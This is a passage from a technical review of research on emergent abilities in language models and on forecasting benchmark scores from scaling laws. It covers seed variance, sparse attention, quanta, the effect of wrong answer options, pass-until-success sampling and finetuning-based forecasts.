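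The experiment closest to a real language model used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then retrained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near 0%. At 10%, the scores split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or higher. Above 20%, every model scored around chance or better. The scores no longer split at 10% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The loss on the right answers also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text formed only one cluster.

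This is much weaker evidence about large models than the toy tasks are about small ones. The 80 models began with the same parameters in all but their last layers, so they are not independent training runs. Guessing on four-option questions would have earned 25%, so a model that scored near 0% was not answering with a valid letter. The split is therefore mostly between models that relearned the answer format and models that did not, and few models recovered much of the original model's knowledge.

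### How much ordinary test scores vary

Repeated training runs mostly get similar benchmark scores, which one might not expect if chance decided which abilities a model acquires. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, which made ten runs per size with the originals. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

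Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights, and these were even more alike. Their final scores showed no sign of two clusters, with standard deviations of 0.1 points on HellaSwag, 0.5 on GSM8K and 1.7 on the much smaller HumanEval.

These studies could have missed a split. The 7-billion-parameter models all scored at chance on standard MMLU, and Madaan and colleagues trained only one of the 13-billion-parameter models that jumped. All the Pythia models scored at chance on several of the harder tests. Zhao and colleagues found clusters near the size at which an ability appears, and ten runs well below that size would all fail. Even near that size, if one run in ten succeeds, ten runs have a 35% chance of all failing.

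Average scores can also be stable across seeds when answers to single questions are not. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their seed, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only about 0.5. The models often got different questions right, but their totals were similar because such differences cancel out over thousands of questions.

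### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Wei and colleagues suggested that some problems need more layers than small models have. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, proved a version of this for one type of task. Given "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", a model has to follow a chain of references to reach the 3. Muşat assumed that a token can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and that it then obtains everything the other one holds. The stretch of the chain that a token knows about can then at most triple with each layer. To follow D steps, a transformer needs at least

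log₃(2D)

layers. The minimum is three layers for 5 steps, five for 100 and seven for 1,000.

Muşat presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage paper, since no scoring rule can give a model credit for a chain it has too few layers to follow. That is right in principle, if the assumptions hold, but the minimum number of layers grows so slowly with chain length that it can hardly explain the jumps in actual language models. By this formula, the 24 layers in Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model would be enough for a chain of 140 billion steps. The true requirement may be far higher, because the proof ignores limits on how much a token can hold. Models can also get around the minimum by writing out their intermediate steps, since each written step passes through all the layers again.

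A test may not show a jump even when each task requires a strict minimum number of layers. A model with too few layers for a chain of 100 steps may still complete a chain of 5, so scores on a test with chains of many lengths would rise gradually as models gain layers.

Having enough layers did not guarantee success either. Muşat trained 64 small transformers with one to eight layers to give only the final answer to three-step chains, and all of them failed. When the training also required the intermediate answers, transformers with enough layers learned the steps, always in order from the first. In a 24-layer model, little changed for 450 passes through the data. Then the mechanism for the first step appeared abruptly, and the model reused it to form the mechanisms for the later steps. Whether a large model acquires such an ability may therefore depend on whether its training text contains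 enough easier versions of the task.

### Attention patterns that models learn suddenly

A transformer interprets each token partly by taking information from earlier ones. Its attention heads determine which earlier tokens it uses, and a head has a sparse pattern if it draws on only a few. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that learning such patterns makes some abilities appear suddenly.

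One study followed Pythia models through training, using the same five sizes as van der Wal and colleagues and again ten seeds for each. In one task, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied widely between seeds, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The pattern was similar for continuing a numbered list and for working out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

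Baherwani and colleagues then tested the cause directly by taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and putting them into the copy saved just before it. With no other change, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one did. This shows that the earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed and lacked mainly the information about where to look. It does not show that a typical head matters, because the researchers had picked the 16 heads that helped most.

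With artificial tasks, the researchers could vary the difficulty. In one, each output bit depended on a few of the input bits, and the model had to discover which. With 16 input bits and three relevant ones, the loss on individual output bits stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. With 32 input bits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right bits, the flat stretch disappeared and the models learned almost at once.

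Scoring does not easily explain these results. In the Pythia tasks, the answer is a single token and the evaluator reads its probability directly, so neither long answers nor too few questions can have caused the jumps. However, a plot of probability can hide early progress, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% looks flat even though it is a large fall in loss. In the artificial tasks, the loss itself drops suddenly, so this problem does not arise.

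How abrupt a jump looks also depends on the interval between saved copies. For most of training, that interval was 1,000 of 143,000 steps, or 0.7% of the run, so a jump late in training is abrupt. But cumulative compute doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a rise in that interval could look fairly gradual on the logarithmic axis of a scaling plot.

Baherwani and colleagues based each of these plots on a single prompt. When they tried several prompts for the copying task, the jump came at different steps for different prompts, so the average over a test with hundreds of prompts would rise more smoothly. They also caution that their models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities were basic.

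### Smooth loss as a sum of small jumps

A model's overall loss falls smoothly, which is surprising if it learns individual skills suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes as an explanation that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, and the model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first.

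Number the quanta in order of usefulness, and suppose that the share of predictions that need quantum k follows a power law:

p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Suppose also that each prediction needs just one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. A model that has learned the first n quanta then still pays a penalty on all predictions that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives

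L − E ∝ sum of p_k over all k > n ∝ 1/n^α

where E is the loss that would remain if the model had learned them all. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and

L − E ∝ 1/N^α

Researchers observe a smooth power law, even though every step behind it is a jump, because each jump is too small to see. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. With that value, only about one prediction in 22,000 needs the thousandth quantum, so learning it hardly changes the average loss. On a test made up only of questions that need this quantum, a model would go from failure to success when it learned it.

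The theory also predicts gradual improvement on tests that draw on quanta from throughout the order, and a breakthrough on tests whose quanta lie close together. The scoring view would then be right about broad tests, where continuous measures rise smoothly, but wrong about narrow ones, where the loss itself drops suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism works on artificial data. They trained networks on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The average loss also followed a power law, while the loss on each puzzle fell suddenly above a certain scale. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) found that the average loss across 64 such puzzles took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median puzzle. The loss on a two-part puzzle dropped to an intermediate level when the network learned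 one part and fell the rest of the way when it learned the other.

It is less clear whether language works like this. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. On some tokens it dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these predictions need many quanta, but concede that smooth learning may be a simpler explanation. The theory can explain a sudden drop by one quantum and a gradual decline by many, so loss curves alone cannot refute it. Testing it would require identifying the quanta independently. Michaud and colleagues tried this by grouping 10,000 predictions of their smallest model according to which parameters they depended on. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, while the theory predicts 1.08. This result is compatible with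 the theory, but also with many other explanations.

The theory also predicts that if a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each quantum, loss should fall as a power of training time, with an exponent of α/(α + 1), slightly below the exponent for parameters. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory usually predicts the parameter exponent accurately but underestimates the exponent for training steps.

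Other studies have found sudden changes beneath smooth loss curves in language models without assuming that everything is learned in quanta. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports clear transitions in how well the language model BERT handled phrases during one training run, while its overall loss fell smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method that groups examples by when and how their loss changes. In both arithmetic and ordinary English, the method found groups of examples with a shared breakthrough that was not visible in the average loss.

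Michaud and colleagues suggest that if the theory is right, people could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Minniti and colleagues found that their network tended to learn more common puzzles earlier (a rank correlation of 0.80). But in their analysis, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the model already knows. For example, the eighth power is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square twice more. Nobody has a way to measure this difficulty for an ability that no model has yet.

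### Testing this on the largest models

A developer could settle part of the dispute with a single large training run by saving copies of the model often, asking each test question in more than one format, and recording how much more probability the model assigns to the right answer than to the wrong ones. If that difference rose suddenly on many questions at once, scoring could not be the reason. The scoring view would be right about that test if the difference had been growing steadily long before accuracy changed.

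One training run cannot show whether another would have jumped at the same point. If success and failure are equally likely, a developer needs six runs to have a 95% chance of seeing both. If one outcome occurs only a tenth of the time, the developer needs 29 runs, and no developer will train its largest model that many times.

Repeating only part of a training run takes less compute than training several models from scratch. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose developers ran the last 10% of training three times from the same saved copy, each time with different text. The average score over ten tests varied by 0.1 points, and scores on single tests by up to 0.9. All this took 1.2 times as much compute as one complete run. But the three versions share their starting values and the first 90% of their training,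 so comparing them would miss the effects of any earlier luck, and Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities can arrive at almost any stage. Splitting the run at 10% would capture much more of that luck, but it would take 2.8 times as much compute as a single run, nearly as much as training three models from scratch.

The remaining option is to repeat training on small models, at sizes around the point where an ability first appears, and extrapolate the share of runs that succeed. The forecast for the large model would then be a probability, which a single outcome can barely test. A developer could make such forecasts for a hundred abilities at once. If each were given a 70% chance, about 70 should appear. Even this test would need large models from several developers, because one lucky or unlucky run could affect many abilities together.

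## How accurately fitted curves predict larger models

The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 were good but covered few tests. To find out how often such curves predict well, researchers have to try them on many tests, including ones nobody would pick to demonstrate a forecast.

### Averages and single tasks

Much of the evidence comes from one collection of models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They described the share of questions a model gets wrong as a function of its loss L on ordinary text:

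error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are positive constants. Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to six small models and forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks was off by 0.05% of the true value for models trained on the RedPajama dataset, 0.14% for C4 (filtered English web pages) and 2.9% for RefinedWeb.

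The forecasts were far worse for single tasks than for the average, so an accurate average is little help in predicting one ability. On HellaSwag they missed by 26% to 82% of the true error rate, depending on the training text, and on ARC-Easy by 5% to 29%. If the true error rate is 30%, a miss of 80% means a forecast of 54% or 6%.

The average was also a favourable case, because Gadre and colleagues had restricted it to tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. The forecast of the average depended heavily on the largest of the six fitted models. Without that model, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Leaving it out widened the compute gap between the largest fitted model and the target from about 24-fold to about 280-fold, as estimated by the 6ND rule. Their forecast of the target's loss was off by only 0.7% across the same 280-fold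 gap.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined these models on all 46 tasks with existing results. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after the researchers transformed the loss, much as Gadre and colleagues' formula does. They sorted the other 28 into five groups. On "inverse" tasks, scores got worse as loss fell, and on "nonmonotonic" tasks they changed direction. Scores on "noisy" tasks improved with a lot of scatter, and scores on "trendless" tasks showed no pattern. On "breakthrough" tasks, a sigmoid described the scores better than the straight line did.

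This scheme counts an S-shaped curve as irregular, however smooth it is, because Lourie and colleagues consider sigmoids difficult to extrapolate. That is fair when every small model sits on the flat left end of the curve, but Meta and others have forecast scores with sigmoids. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks that follow one simple formula, and the share that some formula could predict may be higher. The paper's text gives no total for each group, but reclassifying five tasks would raise the figure to 50%. The other four groups are a problem for sigmoids too. A logistic curve cannot change direction, and no curve helps much when the scores have no visible trend.

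The 39% also measures how well curves fit existing results. Lourie and colleagues did not fit curves to smaller models and then forecast larger models' scores, although Patel and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that most fits fail to extrapolate. The models were also small, with the largest taking about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and 29 of the 46 tasks had failed Gadre and colleagues' 10-point test. Some tasks may therefore look trendless only because none of these models could do them.

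*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tests the S-curve more directly, using logistic curves on 66 tasks. The researchers gave these curves the true loss of each later model, so any error came from the step from loss to score. The average error was 3.6 points, but many scores varied little between models. On MMLU, the logistic curve missed by 3.6 points, while always guessing the average score of the fitted models would have missed by 3.9. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the figures were 6.5 and 7.0. The curve was more useful on HellaSwag, where it missed by 4.0 points and guessing the average would have missed by 6.6.

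The logistic curves' errors were about four times as high on model families left out of the fit as on new training runs of models included in it. These curves pooled models trained on 24 different text collections, whereas a developer would normally fit a curve to its own models, all trained on similar text. The figures therefore probably overstate the error of a careful forecast.

### The same task with other text or another setup

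Anyone who plots scores against loss has to choose the text on which to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama had about the same HellaSwag score at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test with conversations about a passage, RedPajama looked like the better training text when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on code.

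Only the numbers on the horizontal axis had changed; the models' scores were the same. A likely explanation is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a high loss on code even if it is good at English. A developer who used such curves to compare two collections could pick the wrong one.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved cleanly in the other team's. On MMLU, scores improved in both, but the amount of noise and the shape of the curves differed. On BoolQ, only Gadre and colleagues' results showed a clear trend.

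These cases are less alarming than they sound, because the experiments differed. The two teams used versions of CommonsenseQA with different numbers of answer options, so the tests were partly different. One set of results did not show the BoolQ trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Still, a forecaster who borrows a published curve may not notice such differences. Gadre and colleagues' testing software also had a wrong answer key for SocialIQA, a task that Lourie and colleagues left out of their analysis.

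### Why wrong options make scores hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which a predictable quantity becomes an unpredictable score. Three of them had written the paper that attributed sudden jumps to how models are scored. The team studied five model families, including Pythia, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

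When a model is given a multiple-choice question about which gas plants use to make sugar, for example, it assigns some probability to the words "carbon dioxide" out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability is the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss on the right answer. The evaluator divides the probability by the total for all the listed options to get the right answer's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest.

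For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly each of these quantities correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions for log-likelihood, but on only 40% for the share among the choices and even fewer for accuracy.

The drop from 90% to 40% happens because the calculation includes the wrong options. The table gives invented numbers for three models answering the question about plants.

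| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Probability of each of two other gases | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss on the right answer | 4.61 | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share among the choices | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Result | wrong | wrong | right |

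Between the small and the medium model, the probability of the right answer doubles, but the model still picks oxygen. It has learned that the answer is a gas connected with plants, which makes both the right answer and oxygen more likely. A forecaster who knew only the loss on the right answer would see steady progress but could not tell when the model would start to get the question right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rose together as compute increased. For any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

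Continuous scoring does not fix this, because the share among the choices is already continuous. The Brier score is continuous too, yet in the example it gets worse while the probability of the right answer doubles. In the real data, the Brier score correlated with compute no better than the share did. The advice to use continuous measures instead of accuracy therefore makes forecasting easier only if everything that goes into the measure changes predictably with compute.

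The further drop for accuracy is partly an artefact of the statistic. A question that only the largest of eight models gets right has a correlation of just 0.58 with the models' rank in compute, even though this pattern is regular. The drop from 90% to 40% does not have this problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the wrong options do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason to expect gains on some questions to match losses on others. But they measured correlations on single questions and did not forecast any model's score. Krajewski and colleagues' small errors on whole benchmarks suggest that averages can still be fairly regular. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding matters most for the two-stage method, which usually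 ignores the wrong options. They suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but nobody knows whether such predictions would extrapolate.

### Measures made for the task

Patel and colleagues compare a model's predictions with an expert's written solution, so they don't need wrong answer options. They combine ten measures, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxies. For each test, they fit all 80 to the first part of the available training history and keep the one that best predicts the rest.

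They tried this on OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published many copies saved during training. They fitted curves to copies from the first 80,000 training steps and forecast the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The table compares the errors, in percentage points, of curves based on the proxies, on loss and on compute. It shows five of the ten tests and the average over all ten.

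| Test | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxies were best on five of the ten tests and clearly worse than one of the alternatives on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. Each figure in the table is the error of one forecast of one score, so an error of 0.0 or 0.1 is partly luck. The HellaSwag results also show that a curve can fit well and still forecast poorly. All three curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the scores up to 80,000 steps, but two of them then missed by about 10 points.

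The evidence comes from a single training run, and the forecasts were for a longer-trained version of the same model, which may be easier to forecast than a larger one. The ten tests are also fairly easy. Patel and colleagues showed that the proxies can be extrapolated on harder reasoning tests, but they did not forecast accuracy on those tests.

### When equal loss means equal scores

Forecasts based on loss assume that two models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when this holds, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They compared each model's loss L on ordinary text with its loss on the right answers to test questions, and found that the two follow

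task loss ≈ K × (L − E)^κ + E′

where E and E′ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection of text could reach on ordinary text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, its tokenizer or the settings of the training process made little difference. Even Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which has a very different design, had nearly the same curve when trained on the same text.

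This explains why measuring loss on a different text can change which training dataset looks better, and why pooled curves fail on unfamiliar models. But accuracy may not be predictable even when task loss is. One of the Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the right answers followed the formula throughout.

Two later studies found a similar correspondence between loss and accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. All the models fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag, against loss. On tests such as GSM8K, where accuracy was still near chance, they used the loss on the right answers instead of accuracy. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer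 with up to 134 million parameters. On several easy tests, both versions had about the same accuracy at the same loss. The researchers call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and warn that it no longer holds when the training text changes.

Loss can also fail to predict task scores when the text stays the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), adding sub-networks lowered the loss and steadily improved scores on trivia questions and HellaSwag, but accuracy on GSM8K did not always improve with lower loss and sometimes fell. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that loss tracks errors closely on most tasks, but that models using a smaller fraction of their parameters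 do worse on some tasks than their loss would suggest. The researchers think this may be because such models do less computation per token when they answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison of designs did not include mixture-of-experts models.

Loss can be a poor way to compare models that differ in both training text and later training. Among 18 reasoning models from six families, Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss on web text and scores on hard tests. A combination of their proxies had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those scores.

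### Which forecasts to trust

Loss was much easier to extrapolate than GSM8K scores in the Delphi models, a family trained with one recipe from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's loss that used 300 times less compute than the model itself, and it was right to within 0.2%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the GSM8K scores of models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. Its forecast for the largest model was 13 points below the actual score of 25.9%. Including models with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points.

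This is because GSM8K scores in this family stay near zero until about 10²² FLOP. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 covered a far larger gap in compute with a much smaller error, but its small models were already making some progress on the test being forecast. Accuracy therefore depends more on how far up the S-curve the fitted models are than on the gap in compute alone. A forecaster with several models clearly above chance can reasonably extrapolate to about ten times the compute, typically with errors of a few points, but if every model is at the floor, even a forecast that close is little better than a guess.

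*Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, found that the error of fitted curves correlates strongly with how much a benchmark's score fluctuates during training. Scores on a test with few questions tend to be noisier, so such a test can be a bad choice for forecasting even if models are improving on it steadily.

The small models must also be well trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no regular trend in loss with only four settings per size, but 256 gave a curve that extrapolated accurately to a model with 268 million parameters. However, when they fitted separate curves to different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the sizes they had measured and diverged at larger sizes.

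Forecasts for a single test are most reliable when the test has many questions, a fixed format and scores that are already rising, and when the models share their training text and design. Forecasts of an average over many such tests are more reliable still. The evidence for this comes mostly from models trained with at most 10²³ FLOP and tested before any instruction training or reinforcement learning, but the largest Llama 3 model took 380 times that much compute.

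To extend it, several developers would have to register forecasts for a fixed list of tests before training a large model, and publish all the results, including the misses. Each forecast should come with a range, since a method whose 80% ranges contain the true score about 80% of the time is useful even when its central guess is off. The learned predictor in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* came close, with 77.6% of true scores falling inside its ranges, on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The list would also need hard tests on which the smaller models still score zero, because present methods have failed on those.

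## Whether an ability can be forecast before it shows in the scores

The forecasting methods described so far need several models that have already begun to improve on a test, so they cannot be used for an ability that no model has yet. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) poses the problem of predicting the scale at which scores will start to rise, using only models that score at about chance.

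An ordinary curve fit cannot forecast an ability before it shows in the scores. Suppose models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP all get 0 of 200 questions right under exact match. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% would still score zero about one time in twenty, so any curve that stays below roughly 1.5% at 10²² FLOP is compatible with the results. For a logistic curve with slope k = 1, that allows every midpoint above about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, with no upper limit. A flat line that never rises also fits. The forecaster learns only that the rise isn't imminent, and needs another way to get more information from the weak models.

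### Sampling until a model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model try each problem over and over. Their procedure, PassUntil, stops after r answers have passed the check and estimates the pass rate as

pass rate ≈ r / K

where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval's programming problems and 100,000 on other tests. Without such a cap, the test's resolution would have no limit.

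Lower pass rates take more attempts to measure. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a model needs 100,000 attempts on average for one success. For a test with 164 problems that hard, the evaluator would have to generate and check 16.4 million answers per model. If attempts were capped at 100,000 per problem, the model would still fail to solve such a problem about 37% of the time. Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upwards, because an early lucky answer produces a high estimated pass rate.

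Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on code and the other on code and text. They fitted a law of the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4 to the six smaller models, then forecast the pass rate of the largest, which has 2.4 billion parameters. They made the forecast once from the average pass rate over the whole test and once by fitting each problem separately. The second method also used the loss on the right answer for problems that the small models had never solved.

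| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

These are close, but the largest model used only about 2.5 times the compute of the next largest, and it still failed more than 99% of the time on the last two tests. Hu and colleagues had forecast a small gain in a tiny pass rate on those tests, which is useful, but not a rise from nothing to a usable score.

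At such low success rates, guessing matters even when the answers are open-ended. Hu and colleagues removed questions whose answers were film titles that are also common words, such as "It", because any model will eventually write them by chance. The method does not work on multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses hide such rare successes. With four options, it would take more than three billion attempts to reduce the chance error to the size of the effect of a true success rate of 1 in 100,000.

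Some abilities also depart from the law. Hu and colleagues tried eight small tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, pass rates rose faster than the law predicts, so forecasts extrapolated from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

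Hu and colleagues suspect that the acceleration occurs because a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task, and a better one takes over as models get larger. They fitted this explanation to the curves afterwards and did not look for the mechanisms inside the models. A long chain of reasoning steps would not explain the acceleration. They prove that if every step follows the law, the hardest step increasingly holds the model back and growth slows.

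If a model can solve a task by more than one mechanism, sampling from small models can miss the one that matters most in larger models. Suppose each model in a series uses ten times the compute of the previous one. In the smallest model, a crude mechanism has a −ln(pass rate) of 8, which falls by 20% with each step up in compute. A better mechanism starts at 32 and halves with each step. The better mechanism succeeds about once in 80 trillion attempts in the smallest model, too rarely for anyone to observe. A forecaster who fits the first three models sees only the crude mechanism and predicts a 7% pass rate for the sixth, where the better mechanism succeeds 37% of the time.

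Evaluators can also measure weak models without generating any answers. Schaeffer and colleagues related pass rates on school mathematics to the probability that Pythia models assigned to a written-out correct solution. The fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall than those made from compute, and a forecaster would first have to predict the probability that the large model will assign to the solution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also uses output probabilities, but it extrapolates to more queries rather than to a larger model, predicting how often a model will produce harmful outputs that never appeared in a small evaluation.

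### Finetuning weaker models

Finetuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that it makes scores start to rise in weaker models. On MMLU and GSM8K, the curves of finetuned models were still flat and then rising, but the rise began at a higher loss, and more finetuning examples moved it further. They describe this with two formulas:

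score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = a × (log D)^b + c

L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score on the flat part of the curve, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. D is the number of finetuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The forecaster finetunes several weak models on different amounts of data and fits both formulas together. To forecast E for a model that hasn't been finetuned, the forecaster then sets D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

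The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to copies of the smallest model saved during training, all of which scored near the floor, and used the two larger models to find where scores began to rise. On all four tests, the forecast met their criterion for success by coming within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the most-trained copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, scores began to rise at 4.3 times the compute of the most-trained copy the forecast needed. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

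The criterion is lenient for leads this short, because a difference of 0.1 at a loss of 1.8 corresponds to about a threefold difference in compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured. The MMLU forecast with the 4.3-fold lead missed by 0.076, which corresponds to somewhat more than a factor of two in compute. The stated uncertainty was also too small. Even with all the copies included, the true value fell outside the 90% range on two of the four tests, MMLU and CoLA.

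The forecasts were also sensitive to which finetuning examples were sampled. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples at each size. On CommonsenseQA, using only one set gave an error of 0.035, while using only the other gave 1.557, which is useless. They could tell which forecast was accurate because they already knew the answer.

The method took 78 finetuning runs for MMLU alone. Each run is short compared with training a model from scratch, but the forecaster also needs training examples of the task. These may be hard to get for long tasks that combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues also expect finetuning to be less effective on these tasks.

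Nobody knows why finetuning shifts the rise. On MMLU, finetuning that could change the parameters only in a very restricted way shifted it about as far as full finetuning did. The models may mostly be learning to answer with a letter. Madaan and colleagues found that this accounts for a large part of the MMLU jump. If so, finetuning might work less well for an ability that models lack entirely.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond existing models. Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The team predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a model of that size on the same text, and the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters.

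### Splitting questions by difficulty

A flat average score can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by how well the weaker models did on them. They measured performance with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions followed a U-shape, getting worse and then better, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse, and improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until the second improvement on the easy questions, which began at about the point where overall accuracy started to rise sharply. The pattern appeared to varying degrees on five other multiple-choice tests with sudden jumps in scores,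 but not on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores rise steadily.

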